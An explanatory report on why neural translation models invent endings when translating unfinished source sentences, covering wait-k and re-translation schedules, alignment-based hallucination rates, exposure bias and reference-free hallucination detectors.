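# What translation models write when part of the source sentence is withheld

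## Translating a sentence that has not finished

Neural machine translation uses a neural network trained on millions of sentences paired with their human translations. Nearly all of these sentences are complete, but a live captioning service has to start translating while the speaker is still mid-sentence. Given half a sentence, a network trained this way often produces a whole one, whose ending doesn't correspond to anything the speaker has said so far.

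*Low-Latency Neural Speech Translation* (Niehues, Pham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example of an English-to-Spanish model translating an unfinished sentence. When the speaker has said "I encourage all of", the model writes *yo animo a todo el mundo*, "I encourage everyone", with a full stop. When the speaker adds "you", the model changes the translation to *yo animo a todos ustedes*, "I encourage all of you". Anyone reading along on a screen sees *todo el mundo* replaced by *todos ustedes*.

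The words "I encourage all of" are a *source prefix*, the first words of the source sentence and the only part the model has received. The prefix gives some support for *todo*, since the speaker said "all", but none for *el mundo* ("the world"), which turns out to be wrong when "you" arrives. *El mundo* is a *fabricated continuation*, meaning target text that the source prefix does not support and that does not match the full source.

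### How a translation model writes

The classic translation model has two parts. An encoder reads the source sentence and turns each word into a list of numbers that reflects both the word and its neighbours. A decoder then writes the translation one word at a time. (Real systems work with tokens, which are often pieces of words, but the difference seldom matters here.) At each position the decoder gives every item in its vocabulary a probability, and it bases that probability on the encoder's numbers and on the target words already written. In the notation of Ma, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *STACL*, a paper on simultaneous translation, the probability is

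p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the source and yₜ is the target word at position t. In the simplest procedure, greedy decoding, the decoder takes the most probable word, appends it to the translation and repeats the calculation for the next position. One item in the vocabulary is the end-of-sentence token, a symbol that means the output is finished. When the decoder picks it, writing stops. Multiplying the probabilities for all positions gives the probability of the whole translation, and training adjusts the network until the human translations in its data score as high as possible on that product.

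Suppose the source is "I encourage all of" and the decoder has written *yo animo a todo*. It could next choose the end-of-sentence token, which would leave a Spanish fragment, or *el*, which could lead into a common phrase. Nothing in the formula marks x as the beginning of a sentence. A *full-sentence model*, one trained only on pairs of complete sentences, treats the four source words as a complete sentence, and Niehues and colleagues attribute its tendency to finish the sentence to that training.

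According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, large language models with a decoder and no encoder have largely replaced the two-part design for general-purpose work. In these models, the instruction, the source sentence and the translation so far form one text, and the network predicts each token from the tokens before it, as *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains. At the fifth word of the Spanish, the model still has the same choice between stopping and writing something more.

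### When the source is incomplete

Consumer products routinely translate sentences that are not yet finished. Google's Gboard keyboard shows a preview of the translation while the user is still typing (Google help page, *Translate as you type*). In October 2026 Google began to offer live translation of meetings in 63 languages, as audio and as captions (Steele 2026, *Google Meet expands real-time translation across 63 languages*). A newer Google model, Gemini 4 Live Translate, was released on December 2 and covers more than 70 languages. It starts to translate in under two seconds, compared with more than three for its predecessor (McNeal 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live*).

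*Real-time speech-to-speech translation* (Misiunas and Ablavatski, 2025) describes an earlier Google system with a standard delay of two seconds. At an ordinary speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, a speaker says roughly five words in that time, so the translation starts long before the end of most sentences. Misiunas and Ablavatski note that a longer delay improves the translation but gets in the way of conversation.

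Translation that begins before the source sentence is finished goes by the name *simultaneous translation*, and there are two ways to do it.

### Revising and committing

In *re-translation*, the system translates the source again each time it grows and replaces the previous translation on screen. Zeng, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Speculative Biased Decoding for Faster Live Translation*, work on captions at the video-call company Zoom and illustrate the method with an English sentence that arrives in four pieces. When the source stops after the adjective in "This is an example of self-speculative", the system completes the French phrase with a noun, *d'auto-spéculation*. When "decoding" arrives, the ending becomes *de décodage auto-spéculatif*.

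The alternative to revisable output is *committed output*, target words that the system cannot change once it has produced them. Systems that translate into speech must work this way because the listener has already heard the earlier words. Some captioning systems also do so because text that keeps changing is tiring to read. Researchers usually call these systems "streaming" or "incremental".

Comparisons between the two depend on automatic scores. BLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human reference translation. COMET uses a neural network to estimate translation quality, and its scores match human ratings better than BLEU's do. A third measure, erasure, applies only to re-translation. It is the number of words the system deletes for each word of the final text.

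*Stabilizing Live Speech Translation in Google Translate* (Arivazhagan and Cherry, 2021) reports that the app's live transcript originally erased 2.1 words for every word of the final translation, on a test set of English talks translated into German. Two changes, neither of which required new training, cut this rewriting to 0.1 erased words per final word. The app held back the last few words of each translation until the source sentence was complete, and the decoder favoured words that the reader had already seen. BLEU fell from 20.4 to 20.2, and the average lag stayed at 4.1 seconds. The model can still compose an ending that the source does not support, but holding back the last words keeps that ending off the screen.

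*Simulstream* (Gaido, Papi and colleagues, 2025) reports that re-translation is common in industry, where it appeals because it works with an unmodified translation model, while researchers have concentrated on committed output. The paper also compares the two methods on recorded English talks translated into eight languages. Which scored higher depended on the speech-translation model. With SeamlessM4T, committed output reached a COMET score of 0.770 and re-translation 0.747. With Canary, re-translation reached 0.799 and committed output 0.745.

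These figures have a serious gap for the study of fabricated continuations, because Gaido and colleagues score only the final text. Arivazhagan, Cherry and colleagues (2020) do the same in *Re-translation versus Streaming for Simultaneous Translation*, and state that they do not try to measure the quality of intermediate versions directly. A captioning system could display "I encourage everyone" for a second and then replace it without lowering its BLEU or COMET score. Erasure would count the change, but it also counts harmless rewording.

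### The wait-k schedule

A system with committed output needs a rule for when to write. The simplest in wide use is *wait-k*, which Ma and colleagues introduced. The model reads k source words and writes one target word, then writes one more target word for each additional source word it reads. Before it writes target word number t, it has therefore read k + t − 1 source words, or the whole sentence if that is shorter. Once the source has ended, the model writes the rest of the translation without waiting.

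"I encourage all of you" has five words, and so does its Spanish translation. For a model that writes the correct Spanish, the schedule works out like this:

| Target word | Source read under wait-2 | Source read under wait-1 |
|---|---|---|
| yo | I encourage | I |
| animo | I encourage all | I encourage |
| a | I encourage all of | I encourage all |
| todos | I encourage all of you | I encourage all of |
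| ustedes | I encourage all of you | I encourage all of you |

Under wait-2, the model reads the complete sentence before it has to choose between *todo* and *todos*, but under wait-1 it has to choose before reading "you". If it writes *todo*, it cannot change the word when it reads "you" one step later, and has to continue the translation from there.

Ma and colleagues trained their models to write on this schedule. One can also apply it to a model trained only on full sentences, which they call *test-time wait-k*.

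### Word order

Some languages make the problem much worse than English and Spanish do. German often puts the main verb at the end, while English needs it near the front. Arivazhagan and colleagues follow a re-translation system through the sentence *Neue Arzneimittel könnten Lungen- und Eierstockkrebs verlangsamen*, word for word "New drugs could lung and ovarian cancer slow". The German verb comes last, but "slow" is the fourth word of the reference translation.

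After *Neue Arzneimittel könnten*, the system had written only "New Medicines". When the next German word, *Lungen-*, arrived, it changed the output to "New drugs may be lung". Two words later the output was "New drugs may be lung and ovarian cancer", which is grammatical but absurd. The German main verb had not yet appeared, but the English sentence needed a verb, and the system put in "be". It replaced "be" with "slow" only when *verlangsamen* arrived.

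The system erased 13 words while translating this sentence, and its final translation was eight words long. Most of the 13 had nothing to do with the missing verb. Seven were erased when the system switched from "may" to "could" and back again, because erasure counts every word from the first changed word onward. Another was erased when "drugs" replaced "Medicines". The remaining five were erased when the system corrected "be" to "slow", and four of those ("lung and ovarian cancer") reappeared unchanged. Erasure is therefore at best a rough guide to how much a system has invented.

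A more direct way to connect the two texts is *word alignment*, a set of links between each target word and the source word it translates. Software can produce these links from a sentence and its translation. In the German example, a link connects "slow", the fourth English word, to *verlangsamen*, the seventh German one, which shows how long a system has to wait. A wait-4 model has read seven source words by the time it writes its fourth target word, so it has the verb in time. With a smaller k, a model that keeps to the English word order must write something in the verb's place before it has read the verb. Writing a target word before reading the source word it translates is called *anticipation*.

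Niehues and colleagues used alignment to build training material for incomplete sentences. For each source prefix, they kept the part of the reference translation that came before the first word linked to a source word outside the prefix. For "I encourage all of", with the usual links, they would keep *yo animo a todos* and leave out *ustedes*.

### Four kinds of fault

A translation of a source prefix may be bad for reasons that have little to do with the missing words. Niehues and colleagues print a series of outputs with several kinds of fault, sometimes two in the same line.

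The model may mistranslate a word that it has seen. Given "now, I should men", a full-sentence model wrote *ahora debería hombres hombres*, translating "men" as the plural of "man". The speaker was partway through the word "mention". *Hombres* is a defensible translation of the three letters the model received, so the error comes partly from where the input was cut.

A model may leave out a word that it has seen. A second model, which Niehues and colleagues had also trained on incomplete sentences, translated the same input as *ahora debería*, "now I should", with nothing for "men". This omission would be an error in a finished translation, but it seems reasonable halfway through a sentence because a later version can still add the word.

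A translation model given an unfinished sentence may repeat itself. For "now, I should", the full-sentence model produced *ahora debería, debería, debería*. A reader will find this irritating but is unlikely to think the speaker repeated the word.

A model may also add something that the source prefix does not contain, as with *el mundo*. Given only the German word *Und*, a full-sentence model wrote "And and and and so on", which repeats "and" and adds "so on". The rest of this report covers additions, which, unlike the other faults, are hard to notice. A reader who does not understand the English has no reason to doubt *yo animo a todo el mundo*, because it is good Spanish.

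Every translation adds some words that the source lacks but the grammar requires. Spanish puts *a* before an object that is a person, so nobody would call the *a* in *animo a todos ustedes* an invention. More importantly, an added word may later prove right. Much of the literature discusses additions as hallucinations, a term that in machine translation first meant output unrelated to the source, as *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2026) recounts. The paper also notes that a statement that cannot be verified from the source is not necessarily false.

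Ma and colleagues give an example in which the addition was correct. Their Chinese sentence reads, word for word, "Bush president in Moscow with Putin meet". A wait-2 model trained on source prefixes wrote the English verb "met" after receiving only the first four words, before any mention of Putin or the meeting. Its training data contained many sentences that began the same way and went on to describe a meeting. Like *el mundo* in the Spanish example, "met" translated nothing the model had received so far. The rest of the Chinese sentence confirmed "met", whereas the next English word in the Spanish example contradicted *el mundo*.

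## Why missing source words lead to fluent guesses: the theory

We can see how much guesswork like "met" and *el mundo* is unavoidable by imagining a predictor with perfect statistics. It has the exact probability of every way a speaker might finish a sentence, and of every way a person might translate the finished sentence. It lacks only the source words that have not arrived.

### Averaging over the possible endings

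Write c for the unseen rest of the source sentence and y for a translation of the whole sentence. The ideal predictor works out the probability of y by going through every possible c:

p(y | prefix) = Σ_c p(c | prefix) × p(y | prefix, c)

Here p(c | prefix) is the chance that the speaker continues with c, and p(y | prefix, c) is the chance that a translator who has the completed sentence writes y.

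Suppose a speaker can finish the earlier example, "I encourage all of", in only four ways. The probabilities in the table are invented. To keep the sum short, we assume each English sentence has exactly one Spanish translation.

| Rest of the sentence | Probability (invented) | Translation of the whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| you | 0.45 | yo animo a todos ustedes |
| them | 0.20 | yo animo a todos ellos |
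| our members | 0.20 | yo animo a todos nuestros miembros |
| Spain | 0.15 | yo animo a toda España |

The most probable full translation, *yo animo a todos ustedes*, has a 45% chance of matching the finished sentence. Always choosing it would be wrong 55% of the time, while picking translations at random, in proportion to their probabilities, would be wrong 69.5% of the time.

All four translations begin with *yo animo a*, so a system that stopped there would never have to retract a word. Stopping after *todos* carries a small risk, since *todos* fits three of the endings (85%) but "Spain" requires *toda*. The alignment rule of Niehues and colleagues also keeps *todos* for this prefix, but it doesn't account for that risk because it uses only the ending the speaker actually said, and other possible endings could require a different form of the Spanish word.

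The ideal predictor would not stop after *a* or *todos*. It predicts complete translations, and none of the four ends at either word, so the end-of-sentence token has probability zero there. If it chooses the most likely word each time, it writes *todos* (0.85), then *ustedes* (0.45 ÷ 0.85, or 0.53), and then ends the sentence with probability 1. If it had picked *nuestros* instead of *ustedes*, *miembros* would have followed with probability 1, although the speaker has not mentioned any members. A word can therefore have a high probability entirely because of an earlier guess.

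These probabilities are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that of all the translations the predictor gives a 45% chance, 45% turn out right. But even a perfectly calibrated model will fabricate an ending in more than half of cases like this one if it has to finish the sentence without waiting. Getting the safe output *yo animo a* requires changing the task to accept partial translations.

### What one more word is worth

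Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over possible translations. It is calculated in bits as H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). H is zero when only one translation is possible and one bit when there are two equally likely translations. The four translations in the table give 1.86 bits, and any one of the words "you", "them", "our" or "Spain" would reduce that to zero.

In general, a longer prefix cannot increase the uncertainty on average:

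H(Y | longer prefix) ≤ H(Y | shorter prefix)

The two sides differ by the mutual information between the new source word and the translation, which is never negative. Less formally, a predictor given an extra word can ignore it and do as well as before.

A surprising word can still make the translation harder to predict. Suppose instead that nine speakers in ten finish "I encourage all of" with "you", while the tenth says "our" and then one of eight equally likely nouns, each with its own translation. Before the next word, the translation's entropy is 0.77 bits. It falls to zero if the word is "you" and rises to 3 bits if the word is "our". The average after the next word is 0.30 bits, which is below 0.77, so the inequality holds.

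Entropy is also a poor measure of the chance of error. In this example, it falls by more than half, while the chance that the best guess is wrong falls only from 10% to 8.75%. Entropy also does not have to reach zero when the sentence ends, because some choices of wording remain open even when the full English sentence is available. For example, a translator in Madrid might write *todos vosotros* where one in Mexico City writes *todos ustedes*. So the theory predicts less fabrication with longer prefixes on average, but not at every step of every sentence.

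### A model that has seen only whole sentences

Real models differ from the ideal predictor in ways that depend on their training. A full-sentence model was trained only on complete source sentences, so it never learned to sum over possible endings.

The difference appears even when the prefix could be a complete sentence. A speaker who says "I encourage you" may stop there or go on to say "to vote". The ideal predictor allows for every possible continuation, while a well-trained full-sentence model should translate the three words and stop, which happens to be the cautious choice.

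"I encourage all of" is not a complete sentence, so a model trained on full sentences has seen practically no examples like it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, count such a mismatch between training and use among the ordinary causes of error in language models. According to Niehues and colleagues, the decoder then relies on what is typical in the target language and completes the sentence largely regardless of the source. Their example, *todo el mundo*, fits this explanation because the phrase is very common in Spanish. Few English speakers would finish "I encourage all of" in a way that calls for it, so a predictor averaging over likely English endings would seldom write it.

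If this account is right, fabricated endings should appear even between languages with similar word order, and they should sound like stock phrases of the target language. They should be rarer when the prefix looks like a finished sentence. Training on truncated sentence pairs should also reduce them. In English–Spanish experiments by Niehues and colleagues, this training shortened translations of prefixes by about a quarter.

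### A model trained to write early

A prefix-trained model has met plenty of unfinished sentences. In the training formula of Ma and colleagues, the source stops at the last word read:

p(yₜ | x₁ … x_g(t), y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where g(t) is the number of source words that the schedule allows before target word t. With unlimited data, such a model would arrive at the ideal predictor's probabilities for each word. Its difficulty lies in the reference translations. The translators who wrote them had the whole sentence in front of them and were free to reorder it.

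Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Simultaneous Translation by Incorporating Pseudo-References with Fewer Reorderings*, illustrate the consequence with a Chinese training sentence that reads, word for word, "China's west have many big mountain". Its reference translation is "there are many big mountains in western china". Under wait-2, the model has read only "China's" when training requires it to write "there". "There" is correct for this sentence but would be wrong for one about China's crowded streets. The guess is also unnecessary, because "China's west has many big mountains" is acceptable English and follows the Chinese order.

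Another of their training sentences opens with a time clause about China's entry into the World Trade Organization, but its English reference opens with "the two countries will". A wait-k model trained on such material later received a sentence that opened with a time phrase and described a successful operation. It wrote that "the two countries had a complete success in the operation". Even the ideal predictor might start with a wrong subject if it had to write before the subject arrived, but "the two countries" is an unlikely subject for a sentence about surgery. The model seems to have learned too general a link between time phrases and a common opening in its training references.

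This suggests that fabrications should be more common where the two languages order their words differently, and should resemble common sentence openings in the training data. They should be less common when the model reads more words before writing, or when the reference translations stay closer to the source order. In Chinese–English tests by Chen and colleagues, such references lowered the share of target words aligned to no source word by about a fifth.

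The two accounts seem to clash over test-time wait-k, which imposes the wait-k schedule on a full-sentence model. Chen and colleagues consider such a model unlikely to hallucinate, because it always had the full source in training and never learned to anticipate. Niehues and colleagues found that a full-sentence model invented endings. The stopping rule probably explains the difference. Niehues and colleagues let the model write until it produced the end-of-sentence token, so it could finish the sentence by itself. Wait-k supplies more of the source after every word the model writes, so an invented ending has little chance to develop. The translation can still be bad. Ma and colleagues describe their test-time wait-2 translation of the sentence about Bush and Putin as nonsense.

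Besides the alignment rule, Niehues and colleagues tried a simpler remedy, cutting each training pair to keep the same proportion of the translation as of the source. They acknowledge that this forces the model to guess upcoming words when the two languages differ in word order.

### Rewards for guessing

The best-known recent explanation of hallucination concerns large language models rather than translation. Kalai and colleagues proposed it in 2025 and published a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). One part of the explanation is statistical and concerns how models learn to predict text, and the other concerns how developers score the finished models.

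The statistical part assumes training text without a single error. Even so, a model that learns to predict the text must sometimes state falsehoods, at a rate that satisfies

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The left side is the share of the model's outputs that are wrong. Kalai and colleagues define err_iiv ("is it valid") as how often the model's probabilities fail to separate valid statements from random errors in an equal mix of the two. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and δ measures how far the model is from being calibrated. For facts without a pattern, such as birthdays, the sorting fails often. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

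This result does not apply when part of the source sentence is withheld. It concerns errors that come from limited training text, and Kalai and colleagues point out in the *Nature* version that a perfect predictor trained on unlimited error-free text would make none. The ideal predictor in the Spanish example has perfect statistics but is still wrong 55% of the time, because no amount of training reveals which word a speaker will say next. The 2025 paper explicitly excludes errors that depend on "hidden context" missing from the prompt, and withheld source words are this kind of context. The paper's example is a question about phones whose author meant landlines.

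The part about scoring applies better here. Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer loses L points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds L/(1 + L).

With the invented Spanish probabilities, guessing that the full translation is *yo animo a todos ustedes* earns 0.45 points on average if there is no penalty for being wrong, while stopping earns nothing. With a one-point penalty, the guess loses 0.10 points on average, so stopping is better. *Todos* has an 85% chance of being correct, so it is worth writing at a penalty of three points but not at nine.

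Developers respond to scoring rules that penalize wrong answers. A 2025 contest deducted a point for each one, and *DB3 Team's Solution For Meta KDD Cup' 25* (2025) describes how the team trained its model to say "I don't know" to questions it was likely to get wrong. Kalai and colleagues tested having a model answer twice and abstain if the answers disagreed. With GPT-5 on 4,326 factual questions, this raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28 when each error lost a point. It lowered plain accuracy from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it.

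An experiment by Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, is closer to the case of withheld source words. They made maths problems unsolvable, in some cases by deleting key information. One problem about consecutive numbers was missing the start of the series, and a model assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37. All the problems came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the answer was unknown. After ordinary reward training on solvable problems, four models each declined at most 2% of the unsolvable ones. Song and colleagues then made a tenth of the training problems unsolvable and rewarded the models for declining those. Three of the models now declined between 73% and 90% of unsolvable problems, while the smallest stayed at 1%. Accuracy on solvable problems mostly fell by a few points, but by as much as ten on a set of 40 competition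 problems.

Rewards can suppress abstention, and training that includes incomplete problems can restore it, but neither result shows that rewards originally caused fabricated translations. The basic full-sentence model of Niehues and colleagues learned by imitating human translations, without any reward for guessing, and it still invented endings. A critical reading on the forum LessWrong, *Paper Close Reading: Why Language Models Hallucinate*, suggests a simpler cause that fits this case better, which is that models see few examples of abstention in training. Text that begins "The birthday of" and a name nearly always continues with a date and hardly ever with "I don't know". Likewise, sentence-by-sentence translation data contain almost no translations that break off because the source did. The post also questions whether benchmarks are to blame, since the leading models hallucinate less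 even as their benchmark scores rise.

Wait-k produces guesses even without a reward for guessing, because its schedule doesn't let the model wait longer for missing words. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. A translation system can do this by waiting for the end of every sentence, but few people would want that delay in live captions. Training for caution can also go too far. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models learned to avoid hallucinations by putting less information into their answers. A translation model with the same tendency would add delay or leave things out.

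### Learning only from correct beginnings

An older explanation is *exposure bias*, a mismatch between the target words the decoder is given in training and in use. During standard training, the decoder predicts each word after the correct preceding words, taken from the human translation. In use, it predicts each word after its own earlier output, which may contain errors. The decoder may therefore learn to rely too much on the translation so far and too little on the source, so that one wrong word can lead to others.

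Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, tested this on complete sentences. They trained German–English models on medical texts and then had them translate other kinds of text, including subtitles and the Koran. Two native German speakers counted a translation as a hallucination if it was at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. The share of hallucinations rose from 1–2% on medical text to 33–35% on the other texts. A Koran verse warning the listener not to heed those who deny the truth became "Do not drive or use machines", which sounds like a medicine leaflet.

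Wang and Sennrich then continued the training with a method in which the model produces several translations and learns from their scores. This removes the mismatch because the model learns from its own output. Hallucinations on the unfamiliar texts fell from 35% to 29% in one version of the model and from 33% to 26% in another, so most of them remained. Wang and Sennrich say exposure bias is only partly responsible, and note that other researchers consider its importance overstated.

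Their measurements do explain why a model that starts a sentence wrongly tends to continue it fluently. They compared the probabilities that the original model gave to correct translations and to random medical sentences of the same length. The model gave clearly higher probabilities to the correct translations in the first few words, but after that it scored the two sets about the same. Once it had begun a wrong sentence, little in its probabilities favoured a return to the source. Similarly, a model that has written *todo* may continue with *el mundo* largely because of the Spanish it has already written.

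Exposure bias cannot account for the first guess, because even an ideal predictor, which has no exposure bias, has to guess when the source breaks off. Niehues and colleagues provide an indirect test with actual prefixes. They continued training some full-sentence models on the models' own output, using complete sentences. For English–Spanish, this hardly changed the number of words the system later had to rewrite (182,000 before and 179,000 after), whereas adding truncated pairs to the original training reduced it to 101,000. For English–French, the continued training cut the number from 216,000 to 140,000, nearly as much as truncated pairs did. The French improvement is hard to attribute to reduced exposure bias alone, because the scoring formula also penalised translations that were too long.

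### What the theory cannot settle

The sum over endings requires the true probabilities, which nobody has. They depend on the speaker, the subject and what came earlier in the talk. If a speaker has already said "I encourage all of you" three times, *ustedes* is much more likely than it would seem from four words alone. The amount of unavoidable guessing therefore varies with how much context a system receives, and the formula alone gives no figure for any real service.

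The formula doesn't describe what happens inside a network either. Ma and colleagues stress that their model predicts target words without first predicting the missing source words. A word's measured probability doesn't directly show how much the source supports it, since *mundo* would be likely after *todo el* in almost any Spanish text.

Researchers can seldom tell from a single fabricated phrase why a model wrote it. The model may have written *todo el mundo* because its training lacked truncated sentences, because it relied too heavily on the word *todo*, or both. Separating these causes takes experiments that change one part of the training and keep the rest the same. The claim that full-sentence models have never seen an unfinished source may not hold for large language models, because their training text includes cut-off pages and abandoned sentences.

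## How unsupported text is measured and told apart from ordinary error

To test these explanations, researchers need a way to count fabrications. A fabrication such as *el mundo* lacks support in the prefix and conflicts with the full source. Some words meet only one of these conditions and others meet neither, so there are four cases.

| | The word agrees with the full source | The word does not agree |
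|---|---|---|
| The prefix supported the word when the model wrote it | Ordinary correct translation (*yo* for "I") | Mistranslation (*hombres* for "men", the start of "mention") |
| The prefix did not support it | Right anticipation ("met" in the sentence about Bush and Putin) | Fabrication (*el mundo*) |

In this table, a word has support if it translates something in the prefix, however badly. Some words don't fit the categories well. For example, the *a* in *animo a todos ustedes* translates no English word, so strictly it counts as a right anticipation, although the model anticipated nothing.

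Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination depends on what one chooses to count as true and on what input the model had. A live system has only the prefix, so it can at best detect that support is missing, while a researcher with the finished sentence can also check whether the guess was right.

### Counting with word alignment

Most counts use word alignment as a stand-in for support. An alignment a is a set of pairs (s, t), each of which links source word number s to target word number t. Chen and colleagues defined two rates in these terms. The *anticipation rate* is the share of target words with a link to a source word that the schedule has not yet reached. Under wait-k, the first unread source word when the model writes target word t is number t + k:

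Aₖ(t) = 1 if a contains a pair (s, t) with s ≥ t + k, otherwise 0

ARₖ = (1/|y|) × Σₜ Aₖ(t)

Here |y| is the number of words in the translation. Chen and colleagues calculated this rate on reference translations, to find out how much guessing the training data demand. For the output of a trained model, they used the *hallucination rate*, the share of target words that have no link at all:

H(t) = 1 if a contains no pair (s, t), otherwise 0

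HR = (1/|ŷ|) × Σₜ H(t)

where ŷ is the model's translation. The number k does not appear in this formula, because HR compares the translation with the full source and takes no account of when the model wrote each word.

Deng, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Simultaneous Machine Translation with Monolingual Data*, changed the definition to include timing. Their *prefix-based hallucination rate* counts a target word if it has no link to any source word that the model had read by then:

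Hₖ(t) = 1 if a contains no pair (s, t) with s ≤ t + k − 1, otherwise 0

The rate is again the average over all target words. The formula printed in the paper has the inequality backwards, as s ≥ t + k, and Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeat the mistake in *On the Hallucination in Simultaneous Machine Translation*. As printed, the formula counts words that have no link to the *unread* part of the sentence, which includes almost every correct translation of a word already read. Both papers describe the measure correctly in prose and give t + k − 1 as the number of source words available. The mistake seems confined to the printed formula, because a full-sentence model leaves no source words unread and would therefore have a rate of 100%, but Zhong and colleagues report 11.5%.

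### A correct translation that scores badly

Chen and colleagues give an alignment for the earlier sentence about China's mountains. The table shows how each word counts if a wait-1 model writes exactly the reference translation, "there are many big mountains in western China".

| Target word | Linked source word | Source words read | Anticipated | No link at all | No link to a word already read |
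|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| there | have (4th) | 1 | yes | no | yes |
| are | have (4th) | 2 | yes | no | yes |
| many | many (5th) | 3 | yes | no | yes |
| big | big (6th) | 4 | yes | no | yes |
| mountains | mountain (7th) | 5 | yes | no | yes |
| in | none | 6 | no | yes | yes |
| western | west (3rd) | 7 | no | no | no |
| China | China (1st) | 7 | no | no | no |
| **Rate** | | | **5/8** | **1/8** | **6/8** |

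Every word of this translation is correct, but its prefix-based rate is 75%. That rate counts the five correct guesses as faults, while HR leaves them out. Both rates count "in", which English grammar requires but which has no counterpart in the Chinese. The version that keeps the Chinese order, "China's west has many big mountains", scores zero on all three measures. A model can therefore greatly lower its prefix-based rate by changing its word order, without becoming more accurate.

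Subtracting HR from the prefix-based rate gives the share of words whose links all lead to unread source words, here 5/8. Most of these words are correct anticipations, so the two rates together are more informative than either alone. The difference equals the anticipation rate in this example, but the anticipation rate can be higher because it also counts words linked to both read and unread source words. Deng and colleagues describe their version of the anticipation rate as a share of all links rather than of all words, which would make it 5/7 here.

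Fabrication does raise HR. If we link the Spanish example by hand in the obvious way, *yo animo a todo el mundo* has three unlinked words out of six (*a*, *el* and *mundo*), while the correct *yo animo a todos ustedes* has one out of five. In an example from Deng and colleagues, a wait-3 model received an English sentence about how the oceans absorb carbon dioxide from burning fossil fuels, and began its Chinese translation with "NASA says". The source contains no such attribution, so these words count as faults under both definitions, but they add no more to the score than two harmless unlinked function words would.

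### How far to trust the links

The rates also depend on the software that draws the links. Chen and colleagues calculated HR with IBM Model 1, a method from 1993 that links words by how well they translate each other and ignores their positions. They wanted to exclude links based on context alone, which could connect *mundo* to "you" only because both come last. For the anticipation rate they used Model 2, which also considers position.

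Zhong and colleagues used a neural aligner instead. Human annotators had also marked 95% of the words it flagged as hallucinations (a precision of 0.950), and it found 88.5% of the words they marked (a recall of 0.885). This is good evidence that the aligner can find missing links, but not that a missing link means an invention, since "in" would pass the same check.

When full-sentence models had the entire source available, 11.5% of the words in their German-to-English translations and 19.4% in their Chinese-to-English translations had no link to a source word. Missing source words cannot have caused any of these. The rates that wait-k models reach in experiments, which a later section covers, therefore have to be compared with the full-sentence rate for the same languages and aligner, not with zero.

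### Translations that lose the source altogether

The older meaning of hallucination, a translation unrelated to its source, led to different tests. *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) used a perturbation test to provoke such translations. The experimenter takes a sentence that the model translates well, inserts one extra token at the beginning, at or near the end, or somewhere in the middle, and translates the sentence again. The new translation counts as a hallucination if it has almost nothing in common with the old one.

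"Almost nothing" means an adjusted BLEU score of no more than 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1. *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations* (2022) explains that adjusted BLEU counts only single words and pairs of words, whereas ordinary BLEU also counts longer sequences. A variant of the test deletes tokens instead of adding them. It takes translations that score above 0.5 BLEU, removes each source token in turn, and picks out the deletions that bring the score below 0.1.

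Hallucinations that occur without any such interference are called natural. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, divided them into detached and oscillatory ones. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, refined the division and illustrated it with output from a German–English model:

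- An *oscillatory* hallucination repeats words or phrases. A sentence defining the term "aporia" became "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."
- A *strongly detached* hallucination is fluent and keeps only a trace of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a sentence about a hotel in the centre of Stockholm.
- A *fully detached* hallucination keeps nothing. An invitation to move into the rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view became "The staff were very friendly and helpful."

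Guerreiro and colleagues do not count omissions as hallucinations. They also exclude wrong names and dates, because these are mistranslations of something in the source. The two-by-two table makes the same distinction between mistranslation and fabrication, but Guerreiro and colleagues apply it to entire translations. By their standard, *yo animo a todo el mundo* would probably be an ordinary error, since most of the sentence is right.

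Of 44 different fully detached translations, only four were exact copies of sentences in the training data, but the others contained long stretches of text that occurred there often. The stock phrases that full-sentence models add to prefixes may also come from text that is common in the training data.

### Detectors that need no reference

A translation service has no human reference translation to compare its output with, so a practical detector has to make do with the source, the output and the model. The simplest candidate is the probability that the model gave its own translation. Guerreiro and colleagues averaged the logarithm over the L tokens of the output:

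(1/L) × Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A low average probability score means that the model was unsure. This score was the best of the reference-free detectors compared, and it did about as well as COMET, which had access to the reference translation. A version of COMET that predicts quality from the source, without a reference, did much worse. When it was used to double-check the translations that the probability score had flagged, nearly 80% of the hallucinations were lost.

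Several methods aimed at hallucinations also did poorly. One looked for four-word sequences repeated more often in the translation than in the source. It had no false positives but found only 32 of 86 oscillatory hallucinations. Flagging translations with low scores against the reference worked no better on clean text. Guerreiro and colleagues tried a 1% threshold on chrF2, which compares sequences of characters, and it flagged two translations out of 1.3 million.

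They had more success measuring disagreement between translations. They had the model translate the same sentence ten more times while randomly switching off parts of the network, and measured how much the results differed from the original translation. Hallucinations tended to change when the model translated the sentence again. For most of the hallucinations they tried to replace, at least one of the new translations was correct, which suggests that the model could translate the sentence but had failed on the original attempt.

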